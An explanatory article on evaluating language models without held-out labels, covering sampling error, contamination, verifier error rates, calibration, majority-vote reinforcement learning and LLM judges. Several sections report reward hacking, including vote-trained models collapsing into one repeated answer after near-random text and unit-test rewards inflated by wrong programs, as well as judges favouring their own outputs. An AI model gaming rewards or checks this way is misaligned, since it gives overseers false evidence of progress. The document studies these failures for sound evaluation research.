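# How to Evaluate a Model Without Held-Out Data: Self-Assessment, Verification Tasks and How They Fail

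## What a held-out test measures and why one may be missing

Evaluating a machine learning model means estimating how well it will do on inputs it has not yet seen. Developers usually do this with a held-out test set, a collection of labelled examples that they keep out of training and use only to measure the model. Each example pairs an input, such as a question or a photograph, with a true label, the correct answer established independently of the model. The model's measured accuracy is the share of examples on which its answer matches the true label. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community shares as a framework for comparing models.

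Accuracy on the training examples would be a poor substitute for accuracy on held-out examples. A model that had stored every training question with its answer would score 100% on those questions and might fail on all others. Held-out examples avoid this problem because they did not influence the model. If they are also a random sample of the inputs the model will face later, its average score over many of them approximates its average score on those later inputs. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, calls this split between training and test data "one simple trick" in his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*.

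### The standard error

A clean test still gives only an estimate, since another draw of questions would have produced another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population of possible questions. The quantity of interest is the model's accuracy p over that whole population. If each of n independent questions scores 0 or 1, a single score has variance p(1−p) and the average of n scores has variance p(1−p)/n. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between measured and true accuracy, is the square root of that:

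SE = √( p(1−p) / n )

In practice, evaluators substitute the measured accuracy for p. HumanEval, a benchmark of Python programming problems, has 164 questions. If a model solves 80% of them, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 164), or about 3.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 74% to 86%. With 5,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.6 points. Because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many questions.

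Comparisons are somewhat more precise when both models answer the same questions, because questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, which cancels part of the chance variation. If each model's score has a standard error of 3.1 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.4 points if the analyst ignores the pairing, and 3.1 if the analyst accounts for it and the question-level scores have a correlation of 0.5. Even then, a five-point lead on HumanEval could be due to chance.

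The formula can also understate the uncertainty. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, and a model's answers to them tend to be right or wrong together. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual intervals are too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0%.

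### Contamination and repeated use

This arithmetic assumes that the model and the test questions are independent. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the model's training data, breaks that assumption. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% and it has memorised the answers to half of a 5,000-question test. It will score about 80%, and the formula will give a standard error of 0.6 points even though the score is 20 points too high. Adding more questions from the same source would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

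The plainest case is a whole test question copied into the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes subtler ones. Examples with a common origin can end up in both the training and test sets, and the training data can contain near-duplicates of test items that a search for matching text misses. Developers therefore have to check for overlap in several ways. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test instances from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact text matches, retrieval of near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. Someone who holds the training data can do this, but an outsider testing a model trained on much of the web usually cannot tell what that training included. Hardt points out that a worse model may then rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". His remedy is to give every model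 the same task-specific training before comparing them.

A test set can lose its independence without any leak. If developers try many versions of a model, check the test score each time and keep the best, they choose that version partly because it happens to suit those particular questions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that even when a test set stays hidden throughout, the standard statistical guarantees no longer apply directly once feedback from the test guides the choice of model.

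Repeated use of a test set has often done less damage than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews work in which researchers collected fresh test sets for heavily used benchmarks. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. Hardt reports the same pattern for ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, where model rankings change far less than absolute scores when the dataset changes. Most of this evidence comes from a time when everyone trained on the same known data, so it is less reassuring for models trained on the web.

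### Four situations without a held-out test

The most common reason for having no usable test set is that true labels are hard to get. They often come from people, who are slow and disagree. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that this becomes a serious obstacle when evaluation has to run continuously during training. Expert labels are even harder to renew. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions graded by human experts, acknowledges that adding newer models becomes increasingly difficult because the organisation loses access to the experts who graded the earlier ones.

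In other cases, labels exist but are no longer informative. One cause is contamination, which led OpenAI to drop a standard coding benchmark (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Another is saturation, where the best models' scores are too close for the test to separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) examined 60 widely used benchmarks, and 29 had high or very high saturation, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those under two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, which is consistent with the standard error shrinking as the number of questions grows.

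Some tasks are too hard for the people who would have to write the answer key. An open mathematical problem has no key, and a long technical report may contain errors that no available reader would catch. Hardt argues that researchers run out of ways to test models as the models overtake human evaluators, and calls this the existential problem for benchmarking. Existing keys can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists wrong reference answers among the common sources of error.

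The remaining situation arises when a system improves itself by repeatedly changing its own prompts, code or training, testing each change, and keeping those that raise its score. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a loop keeps changes that do not help. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight modifications to a program that classifies forest cover, and the loop scored them on one fixed evaluation set. The researchers then checked every accepted change against 50,000 separate labelled examples. Under some acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were false improvements.

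Some of the winners had won by chance, because the best of eight noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Two hundred rounds also gave many opportunities for error, and later proposals had adapted to earlier results on the same examples. The researchers' method brought the false share to zero. It returns only the decision to accept or reject, not the scores, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. Its guarantee holds only if the evaluation set is drawn independently of everything that shaped the search. A system that writes its own practice tasks and grades itself on them has no such set, and neither does anyone watching it, unless someone supplies labels from outside.

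### Substitutes, and why checking can be easier than solving

Evaluators in these situations can use four kinds of evidence. They can examine the model's own outputs, for instance how confident it is or how often repeated attempts reach the same answer. They can use other models as judges to score or compare outputs. They can apply an external check, such as running a program or verifying a proof with software. Or they can obtain problems that did not exist when the model was trained, which restores a held-out test for a while.

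Judges and external checks are useful only if recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, which is often the case. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's blog, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku puzzles, which take many trials to solve but can be checked quickly by looking down the rows and columns.

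The advantage varies with the task and sometimes reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. He also observes that preparation can create an advantage where none existed, as when an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade or good test cases do the same for a program. But this preparation requires the same sort of expert work that made labels expensive.

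When the checker is a language model, much of the advantage can disappear, because the model may have to solve the problem before it can judge a solution. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, asked 15 models to judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judging models tended to work out their own answers and compare. On hard problems, 39.1% of the cases in which they rejected a correct solution involved a mistake in the judge's own answer.

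### The pass-rate formula

A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output. An evaluator without true labels observes the pass rate q, the share of outputs the check accepts. How q relates to the true accuracy p depends on two kinds of error. The false reject rate r is the share of correct outputs the check rejects, and the false accept rate a is the share of wrong outputs it accepts.

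The correct outputs make up a share p of the total, and the check accepts 1−r of them. The wrong ones make up 1−p, and it accepts a of those. Adding the two gives

q = p(1−r) + (1−p)a = a + p(1−r−a)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same relation using terms from medical testing, where 1−r is the sensitivity and 1−a is the specificity.

If the check's error rates a and r stay fixed while true accuracy rises from p₁ to p₂, the pass rate rises by (1−r−a)(p₂−p₁). With both error rates at 0.10, a ten-point gain in accuracy raises the pass rate by eight points. The pass rate understates the gain but moves in the right direction. If a and r add up to 1, the check accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, and its pass rate carries no information about accuracy. If they add up to more than 1, more accurate models get lower pass rates.

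An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve for the true accuracy, p = (q−a)/(1−r−a). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al., 2025) recommends this correction, using error rates estimated from a small labelled sample. When 1−r−a is close to zero, the division magnifies every estimation error, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable.

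Fixed error rates are a strong assumption. The table shows the results of checking 100 outputs when the false reject rate stays at 0.10 but the false accept rate changes.

| Case | True accuracy p | False accept rate a | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Pass rate q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.10 | 45 | 5 | 0.50 |
| More wrong outputs get through | 0.50 | 0.40 | 45 | 20 | 0.65 |
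| The model also gets worse | 0.40 | 0.40 | 36 | 24 | 0.60 |

The pass rate rises 15 points between the first and second rows, even though the model has not improved. In the last row it is ten points higher than in the first, although the model's accuracy has fallen by ten points. A larger sample would not expose either case, since sampling noise is not the cause. Correcting the pass rate with the old error rates increases the error. If the evaluator still takes a as 0.10, a pass rate of 0.65 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.69, when the true accuracy is 0.50.

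The false accept rate can rise like this without any change to the check, because it also depends on what kind of mistakes the model makes. Zhou and colleagues used one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, to grade mathematics solutions from different models. It accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to make visible mistakes such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to carry an early mistake through a coherent argument. With a false accept rate a of 0.83 and a false reject rate r of, say, 0.10, the factor 1−r−a is 0.07, so a true gain of ten points would raise the pass rate by only 0.7 points.

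These were different models graded side by side, and successive versions of one model may shift less. Still, an error rate measured on one model's mistakes is weak evidence about another's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues for measuring false accepts on the generating model's own errors, because a check can do very well on random mistakes but miss the ones that model tends to make.

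Such errors are large enough to change conclusions. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer showed a difference of 0.113 between two conditions of an interactive evaluation. Correcting each condition with its own error rates cut the difference to 0.032. With 48 labelled examples per condition, the interval for the corrected difference ran from −0.146 to 0.197, too wide to establish which condition was better. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) reports that neighbouring systems in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests.

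### Measuring a model and training it to score higher

When an evaluator only runs the check on a finished model's outputs and counts how many pass, the false accepts are whatever mistakes happen to pass. But the same check can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of output that were rewarded more. A wrong output that passes then gets the same reward as a correct one. If the model can find a type of wrong output that reliably passes, training will make that type more common, and a will rise as a result.

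Gupta and Joshi show that when errors depend only on whether an output is correct, the training signal shrinks by the factor 1−r−a, which also scales a measured gain. These random errors mostly slow learning down. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are more dangerous, sometimes even when they are rare at the start, so a low false accept rate before training is only limited evidence that the rate will be low afterwards. In one study they survey, training with unit tests that let some wrong programs through inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20. The inflated reward would have looked like progress to anyone without held-out problems to check it against.

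Selection has a milder version of the same effect, even without any training. A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest pass rate favours prompts that benefited from luck or false accepts. That pass rate will tend to overstate how good the chosen prompt is, so a fair estimate needs fresh outputs and preferably a different check.

A held-out test matters little for some tasks. Wei discusses AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. The user wants one good packing and does not need the score to predict performance on anything else, so optimising hard against the check does no harm as long as only valid packings pass it. Showing that the system had become better at geometry would require testing it on problems it had not already searched.

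## Confidence and majority votes among a model's own answers

Without labels, the easiest evidence to collect about a model is its own outputs. An evaluator can measure how confident the model is in each answer, or ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Both signals are useful only if the model is more confident and consistent when it is right than when it is wrong. This is often true on average, but it varies by model and subject, and it can stop being true once developers train a model to increase its confidence or agreement.

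### Confidence and calibration

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If an answer has T tokens and the model gave the token at position t the probability p_t, the mean negative log-likelihood is

NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p_t

An NLL of zero means the model gave every token it wrote a probability of 1. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, uses the whole distribution at each position and is high when many tokens have substantial probability. Evaluators can also ask the model to state the probability that its answer is right, which works even for commercial models that don't expose token probabilities.

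Token probabilities partly measure how sure the model is of its wording. When a correct answer can be phrased in several good ways, the model splits the probability among them, which raises the NLL of each. A fluent false statement may have a low NLL because all of its tokens are likely.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate at every level. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, as are half of those it gives with 50% confidence. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. Suppose a calibrated model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and 40 with 50% confidence. It should get 54 + 20 = 74 right, and its average confidence is also 74%. An evaluator who knew that the model was calibrated on these questions could therefore calculate its accuracy from its average confidence, without any labels.

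The calibration gap is a model's average confidence minus its accuracy. Measuring it requires labels, and a gap measured on one set of questions may not hold on another. The gap can also be zero because overconfidence on hard questions cancels underconfidence on easy ones, which stops being true when the mix of questions changes.

Recent models differ widely in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence while getting about 82% of its answers right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Ranking the two by average confidence would therefore confuse how they report confidence with how accurate they are. *Position* (2026) cites findings that reinforcement learning can make calibration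 worse, so the gap can also change between versions of one model.

On very hard problems, a model's stated confidence can be far higher than its accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was defective. On the other 87, the average stated probability was 61.7%, and the model solved 9, or 10.3%. Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, because this selects for problems whose difficulty the model underestimates.

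The model's estimates still helped distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The model's AUROC was 71.4%, but this figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes. Even when the AUROC is high, average confidence can be a poor estimate of accuracy. A model that is 99% confident in every right answer and 98% confident in every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but its average confidence is between 98% and 99% whatever its accuracy.

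The Brier score combines both aspects. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model, tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best score, 0.103. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so its average confidence would have understated its accuracy.

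### How well the signals separate right from wrong

*Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve existing signals and a new one on five small open models and six benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC in percent for four of them, averaged over the models.

| Signal | Mathematics | Reasoning | Knowledge | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 45.2 | 45.9 | 48.8 | 47.8 |
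| Token entropy | 65.1 | 56.8 | 58.2 | 61.5 |
| Entropy over several sampled answers | 66.7 | 59.5 | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| Circe | 77.4 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 |

When asked whether their answers were right, these models did slightly worse than chance. They are older models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the stated confidence of the best models in *ConfidenceBench* was far more informative.

Circe adds measurements from inside the network to the token likelihood. One compares the direction in which earlier layers change the model's internal state with the direction of related changes in later layers. Another tracks how far that state moves, and how sharply it turns, from layer to layer. The combined score averages an AUROC of 71.8% over the six benchmarks, compared with 59.5% for likelihood alone. In about 28% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer would still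 score higher. The method also needs some labels, because Miao and colleagues used a labelled fifth of the questions to choose each component's weight in each subject area.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so they can produce different solutions to the same question. An evaluator can sample N solutions and take the most common final answer as the majority vote, even if fewer than half the solutions give that answer. This requires answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers. The vote is usually more accurate than a single sample because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while incorrect ones often reach different answers.

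Drawing more samples makes the vote more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various others 25% of the time. With ten samples, the right answer will often win by luck, but with 10,000 the wrong one will win almost every time. *TRUER* (2026) describes the same problem in practice, where a pool of 32 samples contains the correct answer but the vote selects another. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the vote also discards information. For example, a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split yield the same winner.

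The share of a model's samples that give the most common answer is an upper bound on its accuracy on that question, because the right answer cannot be more frequent than the most common one. Low agreement therefore guarantees low accuracy, but accuracy can also be low when agreement is high. If 90% of the samples agree, accuracy is 90% if their answer is right and at most 10% if it is wrong. More samples from the same model will not show which is the case, but samples from a different model might, if the two do not make the same mistakes.

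### Using the vote as a training target

In 2025 several groups began to use the majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 64 solutions to each unlabelled question and treated the majority answer as correct. Solutions that reached it earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on the questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its accuracy on those same questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, although it never saw the answers. The same procedure raised accuracy from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

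Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) trained the same model on larger problem collections and tested it on held-out competition problems. With two of the collections, the best results essentially matched those from training on true labels. With DAPO, a collection of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on true labels kept improving accuracy. The reward from the vote jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

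When the reward is agreement with the majority answer, a model can maximise it by giving the same answer every time, because every sample then matches the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 0 to every mathematics problem. An evaluator who tracked only agreement would have mistaken the collapse for the most successful stretch of training. Shafayat and colleagues propose stopping training before the collapse and suggest using a small labelled set to decide when, which in effect reintroduces a held-out test.

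### Why the majority answer grows

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived what the vote does to a single problem. Their training objective rewards agreement with the majority and penalises the model for moving away from its previous version. The strength of that penalty is b, so a small b allows large moves. Let p be the probability that a sample reaches the majority answer. The update that maximises the objective multiplies the probability of each such solution by e^(1/b), then rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to 1. The new probability of the majority answer is

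p' = p e^(1/b) / (p e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

Equivalently, each full update multiplies the odds p/(1−p) by e^(1/b). The true answer does not appear in the formula. With b = 1, each full update multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and three such updates starting from the earlier example give the following probabilities.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
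| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

Agreement rises from 40% to 93% while accuracy falls from 35% to 4%. If the 40% answer had been correct, agreement would have risen identically, and accuracy would have risen too. In the pass-rate formula, the vote is a check with a false reject rate r of 1, because it rejects every correct solution to this problem. Any loss of accuracy therefore raises the pass rate.

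In practice, each round of training takes only one small step toward the full update. As He and colleagues show, the model still converges on its initial majority answer, provided that that answer stays the majority answer and each step raises its probability.

The derivation predicts an early improvement when it is applied to many problems separately. A model that ends up always giving its initial majority answers is as accurate as its initial majority vote, which usually beats a single sample. But the derivation does not explain why the model should later give the same answer to every problem, or why *TTRL* did better than the initial vote. The accuracy of the majority vote on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, so training must have replaced some wrong majorities with right ones.

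### Rise and collapse in experiments

He et al. tested five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, using the DAPO problems. One reward was the majority vote, and the other four measured confidence from token probabilities. Accuracy on competition problems rose at first and later fell. With the majority vote, the early gains matched or exceeded those from true labels, but the reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall.

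The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made solutions too short, since every additional token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text, whose tokens are easy to predict. The majority-vote reward degraded more slowly. Tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, regularisation and number of samples postponed the decline, but even with the most stable settings the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, about four passes through the data.

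He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, rewarding low entropy. They then checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Training changed that answer from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already favored.

Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 training problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more showed reward hacking. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. In support, they found that the model's output distribution moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32.

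Stable votes could still be wrong. In one run, the researchers picked 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. Agreement on these problems kept rising, and after 100 steps none of the votes matched the true answer. Accuracy still improved on two separate competition benchmarks, but this was visible only because those problems had labels.

He and colleagues also measure how long models last before collapsing. Among seven models, those that lasted longer gained more from later training on true labels. As defined, this test needs labels, although they describe it as label-free. They place the collapse at the step where the accuracy of the vote's rewards falls below 1%, and they calculate that accuracy by comparing the rewards with the true ones.

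### How problems affect one another

Two papers from October 2026 try to explain what the single-problem derivation leaves out. Both start from the fact that a training step sums contributions from many problems and applies the total to parameters they share. One concludes that the effects of wrong votes mostly cancel out, and the other that training on many problems together can push the model towards giving the same answer to different problems.

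*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) computed the updates that majority votes and true labels would each produce from the same samples. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore barely affects the model's output on its own problem, and it does harm only if the wrong votes in a batch push the model in the same direction.

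Each problem contributes a vector to the update, and these vectors are added together. Those from true labels partly share a direction, so with enough problems the length of their sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of problems, B. If the errors from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows only as √B, so it shrinks as 1/√B relative to the sum from true labels. With sixteen times as many problems, the relative error would be a quarter as large. On five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true labels, within measurement error. The errors were about as unrelated to one another as those from a random reward.

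Wilson and colleagues then corrupted true labels to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. They measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Flipping about 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at 1, within error. Random flips at a rate ε only shrink the expected update, by the factor 1−r−a, which here equals 1−2ε. The cosine fell to 0.29 when the same share was flipped by a rule that marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. At about 30%, the rule made the update point away from the correct direction.

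The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of reward. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After training on votes, the majority answer was correct for 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling would produce by chance. Nearly all of these problems were absent from the training data, so the model must have learned to correct them from other problems. Across all of MATH-500, majority-vote accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes as the reward, but to 84.5% with true labels.

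Agreement on the training problems rose almost as fast in the run with true labels as in the run trained directly on agreement, so an evaluator without labels would have seen two similar curves. Agreement stayed 9 to 10 percentage points above accuracy with true labels, but the gap grew from 9 to 15 points with majority votes.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study the collapse on large problem sets. Every problem in the model has two possible answers, and the preference on problem i is u_i + λv, where u_i is specific to that problem, v is shared by all problems, and λ sets how strongly v influences the preference. In a language model, v could represent a bias towards short answers or towards a particular number. With N problems, each u_i receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives the signal from all of them.

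At the start, different problems favour different answers and their pushes on v cancel out. Random sampling then moves v slightly to one side. While most problems are undecided, with each answer's probability between roughly 21% and 79%, this small bias wins extra votes for one of the answers, and those votes push v further the same way. Meanwhile, each problem is also settling on its own favourite, after which it resists the shared push. Adding problems slows the settling without slowing the growth of v. Above a critical number of problems, v wins and every problem ends up with the same answer. Ding estimates that number as

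N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

where δ is the size of the initial random bias and G is smaller for models that start out more confident. Apart from a slowly changing logarithm, halving λ makes the critical number four times as large.

In one set of simulations, where the majority was initially right on 80% of problems, the threshold was about 536 problems. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, accuracy fell to 50% while the reward approached its maximum. Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to say which of two groups of digits has the larger sum. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse, and adding one back made the network collapse again. Quantitative predictions were much weaker. Forecasts based on the network before training were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse, and one configuration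 predicted to be safe under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages of training. He and colleagues saw their most stable runs fail after roughly 1,000 steps, and a bias that starts as noise and grows exponentially would be hard to detect after only 20. The measurements by Wilson and colleagues are weak evidence of such a bias. Errors from different training steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Entropy also rose sharply after step 15, which Wilson and colleagues do not explain.

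The papers differ in their practical advice. Wilson and colleagues favour fresh and varied problems, because errors may build up when problems are repeated. Ding's model implies that training on small groups of problems is safer. The experiments by He and colleagues fit Ding's model better, since a run that repeated the same 32 problems about 600 times did not collapse. But Ding designed the theory to account for that result, so it is not an independent test. Deciding between them would require similar measurements on a language model from its first training step to its collapse. A month after both papers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described the field as lacking a formal framework for when majority votes are reliable.

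### Attempts to repair the vote

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, try to get better labels from the same model by sampling in two stages. They draw one set of answers from the model, temporarily train a copy to avoid the model's usual outputs, and draw a second set from the copy. They then choose the answer with the highest harmonic mean, 2fg/(f+g), of its frequencies f and g in the two sets. An answer that stays at 30% scores 0.30, so it is chosen over one that falls from 60% to 5%, which scores 0.09. The method relies on the idea that a correct answer should remain common after the copy is trained. On Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 44.9% before training, 50.2% after training on ordinary votes, 50.9% with the two-stage vote and 53.5% with true labels. The second stage closed about a fifth of the gap between ordinary votes and true labels.

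A wrong answer that the model reaches by many routes will also survive this treatment, and the overall error rate can look good despite it. When *TRUER* examined a vote-trained model late in training, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers. The share of correct rewards still looked high because the vote rightly gave nothing to wrong answers outside the majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside evidence by checking solutions with a tool, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. Asking the model to grade its solutions explicitly takes fewer resources, but the grader may share the mistakes that produced the wrong majority.

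## A model as grader of its own work

A majority vote does not work for an essay, a summary or a piece of medical advice, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge instead. The judge is sometimes the model that wrote the output, or a closely related one. It may then overlook mistakes it made when writing, or rate its own work too highly.

### Setting up a judge

The judge's prompt contains instructions, the task and the output to grade. The judge can score a single output, for example from 0 to 10, or compare two and choose the better one. Comparing avoids the need for a consistent scale, but the choice can depend on which output comes first. Evaluators therefore often run each comparison twice with the order swapped, and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie.

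Many prompts include a rubric, a list of criteria that a good output should meet. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave the judge a conversation and a single criterion, such as a ban on commas, and asked it to answer only true or false.

Whether a judge writes its rationale before or after its score may matter as much as the wording of the rubric. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tried to bring a judge's ratings of 54 code repositories closer to a set of reference scores. Four rounds of changes to the rubric and instructions did not improve exact agreement. Asking for the rationale before the score, with the rubric unchanged, then raised it from 42.6% (23 repositories) to 51.9% (28). When the score comes first, the judge cannot base it on the written reasoning and tends to write a rationale that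 defends it. But the gain was only five repositories, and only three over the original prompt, which had matched on 25.

Whether the judge sees the source material can matter more than which model it is. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that they did not allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range. Three judges were compared on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against source documents, and the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The best judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 without the source, and the worst had 0.775 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share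 of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so chance gives 0.5.

A reference answer helps when a question has one right answer, but it can hurt when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues studied this in news summarisation, measuring precision as the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real error. Showing the judge the article raised precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, possibly because the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

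### Bias or a better answer

Suppose a model compares its own answers with another model's and chooses its own 80% of the time. It may be biased, or its answers may be better 80% of the time. The win rate alone is not enough to tell which. Self-preference refers only to the part of the preference that quality does not justify.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with true labels to separate a judge's justified preference for its own answers from harmful preference, in which it favours its own wrong answer. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified. Harmful preference persisted particularly on questions that the judging model had answered badly.

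Even when a model chooses its own wrong answer over a right one, that does not prove bias. Questions that a model gets wrong are usually hard for it, so it may be close to guessing when it judges them. A judge that guessed at random would choose the wrong answer half the time, whether it or another model had written it. If a judge chose its own wrong answers 50% of the time and another model's 45% of the time, only the five-point difference would be self-preference.

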